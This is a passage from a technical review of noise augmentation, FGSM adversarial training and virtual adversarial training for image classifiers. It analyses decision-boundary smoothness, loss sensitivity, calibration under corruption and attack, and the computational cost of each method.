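| Uniform noise | Not stated |
| Gaussian noise | σ = 0.3 for each input |

The researchers plotted each network's decision boundary and confidence contours. From these plots, they concluded that training on Gaussian noise makes confidence change more gradually than any of the other kinds of training, without hurting accuracy on the original points. They did not measure the spacing of the contours.

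The changes also differ in length, even where the table gives the same number. An FGSM point lies 0.3 from its original. With σ = 0.3 in each of two dimensions, 61% of Gaussian points lie more than 0.3 away before clipping, and 14% lie more than 0.6 away. Gaussian points thus reach further into the other class's region, which could widen the contours regardless of the noise's shape.

### Two training points

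A smaller example isolates the effect of the shape. Suppose the training set has one input and two points, one of class B at −0.5 and one of class A at +0.5. A developer adds an unlimited number of noisy copies of each and trains a network flexible enough to fit any function. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network's probability for class A at each location x equals the share of the noisy copies there that belong to A:

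p(x) = f_A(x) / (f_A(x) + f_B(x))

Here f_A and f_B are the densities of the noisy copies around the two points. For Gaussian noise, the ratio simplifies to

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/σ²))

This is a logistic curve whose logit has a slope of 1/0.09, or 11.1, when σ = 0.3. Confidence in class A is 50% at 0, 75% at 0.1 and 99.6% at the training point.

Uniform noise with the same variance spreads each point's copies evenly up to 0.52 on either side of it. The two intervals overlap only between −0.02 and 0.02, where the ideal confidence is 50%. To the right of the overlap, every copy belongs to A, so the ideal confidence jumps to 100%. The claim of Zantedeschi and colleagues is therefore correct for these two points.

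It depends on the data being sparse, however. Suppose the points of class B instead fill the interval from −1 to 0 evenly, and those of class A fill the interval from 0 to 1. The ideal confidence under uniform noise is then the share of training points within 0.52 of x that belong to A, and this share changes gradually:

| Confidence in class A at | x = 0 | x = 0.1 | x = 0.3 | x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
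| Two points, Gaussian noise | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.6% |
| Two points, uniform noise | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Filled intervals, Gaussian noise | 50% | 63% | 84% | 95% |
| Filled intervals, uniform noise | 50% | 60% | 79% | 98% |

When the data fill intervals, Gaussian and uniform noise both make confidence change gradually. A gradual change therefore does not require Gaussian noise, only that the noisy copies of the two classes mix in varying proportions.

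The Gaussian curve also gives high confidence far from the data. Zantedeschi and colleagues criticize adversarial training for doing nothing to prevent confident decisions in regions without data. But with Gaussian noise in the two-point example, confidence falls only on the side facing the other class. On the far side it keeps rising, and at x = 2, five standard deviations from the nearest training point, it is 99.99999998%. Noisy copies of A are extremely rare there, but confidence depends only on their ratio to copies of B, which are rarer still. Uniform noise puts no copies beyond 1.02, so the training loss does not constrain the network there.

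The training objective used by Zantedeschi and colleagues gives every noisy copy its original's full label, however far the copy has moved, and so trains the network towards full confidence on each one. The network lowers its confidence only where copies of different classes overlap. The objective therefore does not make the class probability follow a normal distribution centred on the input, which is how they describe their aim.

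### Images are much further apart

In any number of dimensions, the ideal logit for two training points under Gaussian noise has slope D/σ² along the line between them, where D is their distance. Confidence therefore rises from 25% to 75% over a distance of

2.2 · σ²/D

For the two points above, which are 1 apart, this distance is 0.2. Two MNIST digits of different classes can easily be 10 apart, since a digit typically has an L2 length of about 9. With σ = 0.3, the same rise between them happens over a distance of only 0.02, or 0.2% of the way from one image to the other, so the ideal curve for Gaussian noise is almost a step too.

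A real network is unlikely to learn even this narrow transition, because no training examples fall there, even with the noise added. In the two-point example, the midpoint is 1.7 standard deviations from each training point, and about 5% of the noisy copies cross it. Between the two digits, the midpoint is 17 standard deviations away, so how gradually the network's confidence changes there depends on how it extrapolates.

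Noise training can even make confidence rise, rather than gradually decline, as a small amount of noise is added to an image. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05 added to every image, then measured its average loss on 1,000 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and higher on clean images. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so the network on the whole fitted lightly corrupted images better than clean ones.

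Kireev and colleagues call this σ-overfitting. They attribute it to the thin shell that noisy copies form around an image in high dimensions. Lowering the average loss on the shell does not guarantee a low loss inside it. A two-dimensional toy study cannot reveal the problem because the noisy copies also fill the inside.

Leaving half of each training batch clean largely removed the effect on CIFAR-10 and raised clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%. It worked less well on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. There, the loss of a network trained this way rose and then fell as the noise increased, and its peak, at a noise level of about 0.2, was 1.6 times the loss at 0.45. Adversarial training with an L2 limit of 0.1 showed no such pattern on either data set. Zantedeschi and colleagues used a training set in which only 9% of the images were clean, and they did not check for σ-overfitting.

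### The same shapes in 100 dimensions

Two years before the toy study of Zantedeschi and colleagues, Miyato and colleagues used the same two shapes, circles and half-moons, and reached a less favourable conclusion about random changes. They mapped the shapes linearly into 100 dimensions, so all the data lay in a flat plane. Each training set had only 16 points, and each test set had 1,000. They used a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, tuned the settings of each method, and repeated the experiment 50 times with new samples.

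Their contour plots, drawn for one sample of each shape, gave these results:

| Training | Half-moons | Circles |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | Wrong boundary | Wrong boundary |
| Penalty on squared weights | Wrong boundary | Wrong boundary |
| Dropout | Wrong boundary | Right boundary |
| Random perturbation training (RPT) | Right boundary | Wrong boundary |
| Adversarial training | Right boundary | Right boundary |
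| VAT | Right boundary | Right boundary |

Adversarial training and VAT also had much lower test errors than the other methods, averaged over the 50 repetitions.

The number of dimensions is one likely reason for the different conclusions. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 2% of its squared length in any given plane. The Gaussian noise in the 2017 toy study had a typical length of 0.42, all of it in the plane of the data. If the linear map preserves distances, a random change in 100 dimensions must have a length of 3 to move a point that far within the plane. Miyato and colleagues included this length in their search for RPT, which ranged from 0.2 to 4, but almost all of such a change is in directions in which neither the training data nor the test data vary. VAT avoids this problem by searching for the most sensitive direction.

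The number of training points matters too. Sixteen points leave large gaps along each curve, and the training data do not determine where the boundary runs in those gaps. Without regularization, the network fitted the training points perfectly but drew the boundary in the wrong place. Zantedeschi and colleagues do not state how many points they used. With densely sampled curves, even an ordinary network would find roughly the right boundary, and the methods could then differ only in the spacing of their contours.

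Zantedeschi and colleagues also had a different goal from Miyato and colleagues. They looked for gradual contours, while Miyato and colleagues looked for a boundary in the right place. Unlike noise augmentation, RPT uses a penalty that needs no labels. The two results are compatible, but the 100-dimensional study is closer to image classification, where there are many more input dimensions than directions that matter.

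Miyato and colleagues also warn against treating smoothness as a goal in itself. They measured it by how little the prediction changes under the small input change that affects it most. They note that, with enough regularization, a weight penalty, dropout or RPT can make a model smooth by this measure by flattening its predictions everywhere, which lowers accuracy. Their networks were smoothest at the start of training, when they gave both classes nearly equal probability around every point.

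In their longer paper on VAT, Miyato and colleagues use this to argue against random noise. If a model is much more sensitive in one direction than in the others, smoothing it equally in all directions leaves the imbalance in place. A method meant to make a model equally smooth in every direction should therefore smooth it most in the directions where it is least smooth.

### The size of the loss gradient

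Zantedeschi and colleagues also measured the loss sensitivity of each network on MNIST:

| Training | Loss sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0609 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.1215 |
| Label smoothing | 0.2289 |
| FGSM | 0.0748 |
| VAT | 0.0741 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0244 |
| Gaussian noise, bounded ReLU | 0.0753 |

Gaussian noise cut the sensitivity by 60%, while FGSM training and VAT raised it by a little over 20%. Zantedeschi and colleagues conclude that noise gives the smoothest model. But the combination they recommend, noise with the bounded ReLU, was slightly less smooth on this measure than FGSM training.

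The ranking also does not match the paper's robustness results. The VAT-trained network had a higher sensitivity than the undefended one, yet FGSM needed a change about 50% larger to fool it. FGSM needed the largest change to fool the network defended with noise and the bounded ReLU, but that network had three times the sensitivity of the one defended with noise alone.

Saturation helps explain the mismatch. In a two-class model, the gradient of the loss has length (1 − p) times the slope of the logit, where p is the probability of the correct class. As p approaches 1, the first factor shrinks toward zero, however steep the slope. An overconfident model therefore looks smooth at the images it classifies correctly. In the two-point example, the loss gradient even moves in the opposite direction from the contours:

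| Gaussian noise | Distance over which confidence rises from 25% to 75% | Confidence at a training point | Loss gradient at a training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.02 | Almost exactly 100% | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| σ = 0.3 | 0.20 | 99.6% | 0.043 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 88.1% | 0.48 |

More noise makes the ideal confidence change more gradually but increases the loss gradient at the training points. The model with the most abrupt transition therefore has the lowest loss sensitivity and counts as the smoothest by that measure.

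The same mechanism may explain the highest value in the MNIST results. Label smoothing sets the target probability to 0.9, so the factor 1 − p stays near 0.1 instead of approaching zero. The bounded ReLU might have a similar effect, because capping the units' outputs makes very large logits harder to reach.

A few misclassified images can also dominate the average gradient length. Suppose training doubles the weights and bias of the two-class model with 784 inputs, so that a correctly classified image has a logit of 6 and a loss gradient of length 0.014. A misclassified image with a logit of −6 has a loss gradient of length 5.6, about 400 times as large. If 1% of the test images are misclassified this way, the average is 0.070, and they contribute 80% of it. Correcting half of them would lower the average to 0.042 without making the model flatter. Some of the differences between the defenses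 could therefore reflect clean test errors, which Zantedeschi and colleagues do not report.

They present loss sensitivity as an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change anywhere. But loss sensitivity is an average over test images, so it cannot estimate a maximum over all inputs. An attacker needs only one steep direction a short distance from the image, and the gradient at the image itself may not reveal it, as happens with gradient masking.

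A better measure would compare the slope with the lead of the winning class. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* gives one, a lower limit on the distance to the boundary that holds as long as the logits are close to linear:

(z_A − z_B) / (√2 · ‖G‖)

Here z_A and z_B are the logits of the correct class and its closest rival, and ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes of all the logits with respect to the pixels. Doubling every logit doubles the numerator and the denominator, so overconfidence from larger logits does not increase the result. If the two-class model splits its single logit evenly into +z/2 for A and −z/2 for B, the formula gives 1.07, the true distance.

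On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, adding noise to every layer but the output shrank these slopes more than noise augmentation, which adds noise only to the images. The networks with noise in these layers also lost accuracy most slowly as the test images became noisier.

Part of the low sensitivity of the model trained with Gaussian noise in the 2017 comparison is probably genuine, since Carlini and Wagner also found that noise training moved the boundary further from the images. But the boundary was only 30% further away on MNIST, a small effect compared with the 60% cut in sensitivity.

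Saturation can distort the results of an attack as well as a smoothness measure. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tests this with models that are deliberately or accidentally overconfident. The attacker divides the model's logits by a single number, the temperature, chosen to give the lowest loss on a separate validation set. For an overconfident model the temperature is greater than 1, so the division lowers confidence without changing any prediction. This significantly reduced the apparent robustness of the overconfident models. It worked less well on models with extremely low confidence, for which the temperature must be between 0 and 1.

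### How to measure calibration

A perfectly calibrated model is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a model falls short of this. To compute it, researchers sort the test images into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of images. If a network assigns 95% confidence to every image and gets 80% of them right, its ECE is 15%.

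ECE doesn't measure whether a model is useful. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a model that always gives every class a probability of 10% has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 10%. ECE also doesn't measure where the decision boundary lies. Dividing the logits by a temperature can greatly improve ECE without altering the predictions or how far an attacker must move an input to change one.

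### Calibration after noise training and adversarial training

*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* gives a theoretical reason to expect noise to help. It shows that noise penalizes functions that oscillate rapidly as the input changes. In experiments where networks learned to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves of different frequencies, those trained with noise learned slower-varying functions than those trained without it. Such functions score lower on measures of model complexity, and earlier work had linked low complexity to good calibration.

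The same paper tests the prediction on small networks for SVHN and CIFAR-10. With Gaussian noise, the networks had a lower ECE and made fewer near-certain predictions. The size of the benefit from noisy images alone remains unclear, because the paper reports the results in graphs and the noise went into the hidden layers as well as the images.

Kireev and colleagues compared training on noisy images with adversarial training. They used one-step adversarial training with an L∞ limit, as in FGSM, and with an L2 limit. They measured calibration on images with 15 kinds of corruption. The first two columns give accuracy.

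| Data set and training | Clean | Corrupted | ECE on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10, all images noisy | 92.5% | 80.5% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10, half noisy | 93.2% | 85.0% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one-step L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet-100, all images noisy | 86.4% | 46.7% | 11.7% |
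| ImageNet-100, half noisy | 83.8% | 55.2% | 6.1% |
| ImageNet-100, FGSM | 86.5% | 47.7% | 12.4% |
| ImageNet-100, one-step L2 | 86.3% | 48.4% | 9.4% |

Adding Gaussian noise to half the training images gave the best calibration on both data sets. The test unfairly favors this method, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions and resembles some of the others. The share of noisy images made more difference than the choice between noise and adversarial training. When every training image was noisy, calibration on ImageNet-100 was worse than after ordinary training, even though Kireev and colleagues chose a σ of only 0.001, about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image.

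Uniformly lower confidence does not fully explain the gains on CIFAR-10. Kireev and colleagues also fitted a temperature to each network on clean images, which removes any uniform overconfidence. The ECE on corrupted images then fell to 11.3% for the ordinary network, 6.7% for the FGSM-trained one and 5.8% for the one trained with the L2 limit, so the adversarially trained networks were still better calibrated.

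These adversarially trained networks differ from the robust ones in the previous section. Kireev and colleagues chose ε for accuracy on corrupted images, and the best value for FGSM training on CIFAR-10 was 1/255, an eighth of the usual attack size. At 8/255, they switched to ten-step PGD to avoid catastrophic overfitting, and accuracy on corrupted images fell to 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training. The ECE tended to keep falling as ε grew, but they note that this is expected when a model's predictions move toward equal probabilities for all classes.

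For a developer who mainly wants good calibration, AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image, is a better choice than noise or adversarial examples. Models trained with it had an ECE of 6.9% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and lost almost no clean accuracy. Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Noise*, compared many kinds of training noise and also found AugMix among the most effective for images, along with ordinary random cropping and flipping. Gaussian noise did best at predicting numbers from tables of data. The study found it difficult to improve accuracy and calibration at the same time, and left adversarial attacks to future work.

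### Confidence under attack

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on networks that resist strong attacks. The researchers collected 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, trained an ordinary counterpart for each architecture, and recorded the confidence of both on clean images, PGD examples and examples from Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

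On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary networks were highly confident in nearly all their predictions, including the wrong ones. The robust networks were less confident overall, and their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Under PGD, the ordinary networks were more confident when wrong than when right, so low confidence was a misleading sign of error. The confidence of the robust networks changed much less. These results extend an earlier finding by Goodfellow and colleagues that their FGSM-trained network was less confident in its mistakes than an ordinary one, although its confidence in them still averaged 81.4%.

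Grabinski and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident than ordinary ones but not always better calibrated, especially on clean images. Some had too little confidence in their correct answers. These included one network that restricts the length of its internal signals and another that combines three networks. Their ordinary counterparts had the same problem, which suggests that the architecture caused it, not the training.

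Grabinski and colleagues report average calibration errors on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for robust ones. Under the standard definition, a network with 95% accuracy and an average confidence of at least 95% cannot have an expected calibration error above 0.10. They define a family of errors, some of which give more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, and this may explain the high values. The difference between the two groups agrees with their plots, but the figures are not comparable with those of Kireev and colleagues.

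Training data may also explain part of the difference, since many of the robust networks had learned from extra images that their ordinary counterparts never saw. Earlier work cited by Grabinski and colleagues found that ReLU units raise confidence whether or not the prediction is correct. The networks that combined adversarial training with improved activation functions or improved downsampling (the step that shrinks the image inside the network) were even better calibrated.

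A developer could reject any image that the network classifies with low confidence. Grabinski and colleagues found that this worked for robust networks on clean images and on PGD examples, which resemble the examples those networks were trained on. The benefit did not carry over to Square Attack, where confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as poorly in robust networks as in ordinary ones.

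A developer can also train a model directly for low confidence. Grabinski and colleagues describe an earlier method in which the training target is full confidence on clean images and equal probabilities for all classes on adversarial examples. This comes closer to the gradual decline in confidence that Zantedeschi and colleagues wanted than training on any of their five kinds of artificial point, because the target changes as the input moves away from the data.

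The effect of VAT on calibration is harder to predict. Its penalty depends only on how much the prediction changes within a neighbourhood, so a constant confidence of 60% satisfies it as well as a constant 99%. The ordinary loss on the labelled images still raises confidence, and VAT then spreads that confidence to the surrounding points. When labels are scarce, Miyato and colleagues often add a penalty on uncertain predictions, which improves accuracy on clean images but also makes the network more confident in its mistakes. A VAT-trained network could therefore have smooth predictions and poor calibration.

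## Computational cost

One of the main arguments that Zantedeschi and colleagues make for Gaussian noise is that it comes "at practically no cost", because drawing a random point takes much less computation than generating an adversarial one and the developer trains only one model.

Most training time goes into the forward pass, in which the network computes its prediction, and the backward pass, in which it computes the gradient. Ordinary training does one of each for every image in every epoch (one run through the training set). The pair, called a pass for short, is a convenient unit for measuring computation.

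### Counting passes

The number of backward passes depends on what a method can reuse. FGSM training on both clean images and FGSM examples needs two. The pass on the clean image gives the gradient for the parameters and, with almost no extra work, the gradient for the pixels, and a second pass trains on the FGSM example. If the code computes the two gradients separately, the total is three. The random-start version of Wong and colleagues computes its pixel gradient at a randomly shifted point, so it cannot reuse a pass on the clean image. It still needs only two passes because it trains only on the perturbed images.

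VAT makes one pass on the clean image, K passes to search for the adversarial direction and one pass on the perturbed image. Miyato and colleagues therefore count K + 2 passes, or three with the usual single iteration.

A more precise count treats the two parts of the backward pass separately. One part propagates gradients back through the layers to the pixels, and the other computes the gradients of the weights. Each takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so a full training pass takes about as much as three forward passes. A search step doesn't need weight gradients, so efficient code can perform one with the computation of about two forward passes. The last column of the table assumes such code.

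| Training | Passes per original image | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 3 |
| Noisy image in place of the clean one | 1 | 3 |
| Clean image and one noisy copy | 2 | 6 |
| Clean image and ten noisy copies | 11 | 33 |
| Clean image and FGSM example | 2 | 6 |
| Random-start FGSM example only | 2 | 5 |
| VAT, one power iteration | 3 | 8 |
| PGD example only, ten steps | 11 | 23 |

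Stalder and colleagues similarly count one step of adversarial training as 27 forward passes. They put its total computation at about nine times that of ordinary training, which implies three forward passes for an ordinary step. Their training follows TRADES with a ten-step search. The 27 passes could consist of 20 for the search, one for the clean prediction that the search compares against, and six for training on the clean and changed images.

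VAT requires more computation than three passes when it also uses unlabelled images. Miyato and colleagues computed the ordinary loss on 64 labelled images and the VAT penalty on 256 images per update in their MNIST experiments with few labels. Each update took nine or ten times as much computation as an ordinary update on the 64 labelled images.

### Is noise nearly free?

Drawing noise takes little computation. Stalder and colleagues count 67,680 arithmetic operations to add Gaussian noise to a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.69 billion for one forward pass through the smallest of their wide residual networks. If a developer trained that network on each clean image and ten noisy copies, drawing the noise would take about 1/80,000 of the total computation.

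The added computation comes from training on the noisy copies. Ten copies raise the number of passes per image from one to 11, the same as PGD training with ten steps. If weight gradients are counted separately, the ten copies take over 40% more computation than PGD training, because every noisy copy needs weight gradients and the PGD search steps do not. FGSM training with clean images takes less than a fifth as much computation as training with ten noisy copies.

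These ratios are per epoch, and a network that sees 11 versions of each image in an epoch may need fewer epochs. With one eleventh as many epochs, training would take the same total computation as ordinary training. Zantedeschi and colleagues don't report training times or numbers of epochs, so their overhead is unknown.

Noise adds almost no computation when noisy images replace clean ones. Bishop's version, which draws fresh noise each time an image is presented, needs one pass per image, as does the version by Kireev and colleagues that leaves half of each batch clean. The 2017 claim is therefore true of noise augmentation in general but doubtful for the ten added copies in the benchmark.

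Zantedeschi and colleagues also argue that because noise takes little compute to generate, they can explore more directions around each image than adversarial training can. The advantage is smaller than this suggests, because training on each noisy point still takes a pass. With 11 passes in total, ten remain after the clean pass. That is enough to train on ten random directions, at one pass each, or on five FGSM directions found from different random starts, at two passes each. Noise therefore covers twice as many directions with the same compute, though most random directions hardly affect the prediction.

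### The second training run

Adversarial training takes two training runs only in the "train + attack + retrain" procedure. Developers usually generate new adversarial examples at each update instead, which takes only one training run.

Retraining is also cheaper than ten noisy copies if all the runs have the same number of epochs. Over 30 epochs, the costs per original image are:

- FGSM examples made during training: 60 passes
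- an ordinary run, one pass to make the FGSM examples, and a second run on clean and FGSM images: 91 passes
- one run with ten noisy copies: 330 passes

### Measured training times

Wong and colleagues timed three kinds of adversarial training on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. They trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 until it reached 45% accuracy under PGD with ε = 8/255. One of the three, "free" adversarial training, updates the weights and the perturbation from the same backward pass and repeats each batch eight times in a row. Its epochs therefore take about as long as ordinary ones.

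| Training | Passes per image and epoch | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" | 1 | 13.08 | 80 | 17.44 |
| Random-start FGSM | 2 | 25.36 | 15 | 6.34 |
| PGD, seven steps | 8 | 104.94 | 10 | 17.49 |

The times per epoch are in the ratio 1 : 1.94 : 8.02, which almost exactly matches the pass counts. At this rate, an epoch with ten noisy copies would take about 144 seconds, much longer than an epoch of seven-step PGD training. The number of epochs matters as much as the time each one takes. An epoch of PGD training takes about four times as long as one of FGSM training, but PGD training needed fewer epochs, so it took less than three times as long in total.

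The training recipe can affect training time more than either. All three runs used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, both of which shorten training. The original PGD code of Mądry and colleagues took about 83 hours on the same hardware, though with a different network. For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues needed 12 hours on four GPUs with FGSM training and 52 hours with "free" training.

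De Jorge and colleagues compare methods by number of passes instead of running time. N-FGSM needs two passes, like FGSM, because adding noise takes no measurable time. GradAlign takes three times as long because it computes second derivatives. Adding a second attack step takes longer than adding noise and is less reliable. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, two-step PGD training, which needs three passes, averaged 9.6% accuracy under PGD and varied widely between runs, while N-FGSM reached 27.7%.

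Other recent measurements mostly agree with the count of passes. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tuned pretrained networks and found that FGSM took a quarter of the time of seven-step PGD, which matches the ratio of two passes to eight. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies the same count to networks that predict the results of actions instead of classifying images. Single-step training there doubles the number of backward passes, and each further PGD step adds one.

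*Ignition Phase* (2025) is an exception, and timed ResNet-50 on an RTX 4090D. An ordinary epoch took 19.25 seconds and an epoch with 20-step PGD took 123.85 seconds, which is 6.4 times as long, although PGD needs 21 times as many passes. This difference would make sense if more than half of the ordinary epoch went on work that PGD doesn't repeat at each step, such as loading images. Training on noisy copies stored on disk would benefit less from this, because the computer has to load every copy.

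How much longer adversarial training takes than ordinary training also varies between data sets. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that, with PreActResNet-18, PGD training took 5.8 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 (18.73 minutes against 3.25) but 3.6 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet-200, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The paper's method, which applies adversarial training selectively, cut the time on CIFAR-100 from 36.6 minutes to 16.0 with a selection ratio of 20%, about twice the time of ordinary training.

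Noise can reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. Stalder and colleagues estimate that networks with their noise-and-filter preprocessor match the AutoAttack accuracy of earlier networks with 15% to 50% of the training computation. The estimate compares two straight lines fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of computation, and the advantage shrinks for larger networks. The estimate covers the noise and filter together, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from the noise.

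### Costs that the count leaves out

Tuning adds computation because every value of σ or ε that a developer tries requires another training run. FGSM training avoids the search for ε, since the attack that the developer wants to resist determines it, but the random start and the step size may still need adjusting to avoid collapse. The attack does not determine σ in this way. For VAT, tuning ε alone is usually enough.

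Tuning can take far more compute than the final run. Stalder and colleagues trained each of their small networks in at most four hours on one RTX 3090. They also used four to eight cards for about two weeks to tune settings and test their code, enough time for at least 330 such runs.

**Memory.** Search steps run one after another, so they add time but little memory. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) measured 4.56 GB for FGSM training and 4.47 GB for PGD training, although PGD took 3.5 times as long. Some single-step variants use much more memory. The variant with prior-guided initialization used 18.57 GB, probably because it stores perturbations from earlier epochs for reuse.

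Storing noisy copies of the training images takes up memory, which the developer can avoid by drawing fresh noise during training. The CIFAR-10 training set with ten noisy copies of each image occupies 6.8 GB in 32-bit numbers, compared with 0.15 GB for the 8-bit originals.

**Monitoring and testing.** The check that Wong and colleagues recommend for catastrophic overfitting adds little computation. With batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, an epoch of FGSM training has 391 updates, and a five-step PGD attack on one batch takes about as much computation as three updates. If the check detects catastrophic overfitting, however, the developer may have to repeat the training run.

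Testing robustness properly takes a lot of computation, whichever defense the developer chooses. The PGD attack of Wong and colleagues, with 50 steps and ten restarts, needs up to 500 passes per image, or 5 million for the CIFAR-10 test set, while their 15 epochs of FGSM training took 1.5 million passes. Stalder and colleagues needed about five hours to attack a small network that had taken at most four hours to train.

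### Cost at prediction time

None of the four methods changes the network's structure, so a trained network still classifies an image in one forward pass. Adding noise to the image before classification, as Stalder and colleagues do, requires almost no extra computation if the network classifies only one noisy copy.

Randomized smoothing, by contrast, requires many forward passes per image at test time. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues classifies 100,100 noisy copies of an image to give it a label and a guaranteed radius. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs takes as much computation as 12 million forward passes, so certifying 120 images takes as much as training the network. Certifying the whole test set takes as much as 83 training runs.

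A developer can use fewer copies if a smaller guaranteed radius is acceptable. With σ = 0.25, if all the copies receive the same label, the guaranteed radius is 0.95 with 100,000 copies, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.38 with 100.

The table lists the computational requirements of the four methods in their usual forms. The labels column shows only whether a method uses labels to find the perturbation, since all four use them in the ordinary loss.

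| Method | Passes per training image | Tuning parameters | Labels needed to find the change | Forward passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise augmentation | 1 if noise replaces clean images; N + 1 with N added copies | σ, number or share of noisy images | No | 1; about 100,000 with randomized smoothing |
| Uniform noise augmentation | 1 if noise replaces clean images; N + 1 with N added copies | ε, number or share of noisy images | No | 1; about 100,000 with randomized smoothing |
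| FGSM adversarial training | 2 | ε, random start, step size | Yes, in the standard form | 1 |
| VAT | K + 2, usually 3 | ε; penalty weight and K usually stay at 1 | No; unlabelled images also work | 1 |
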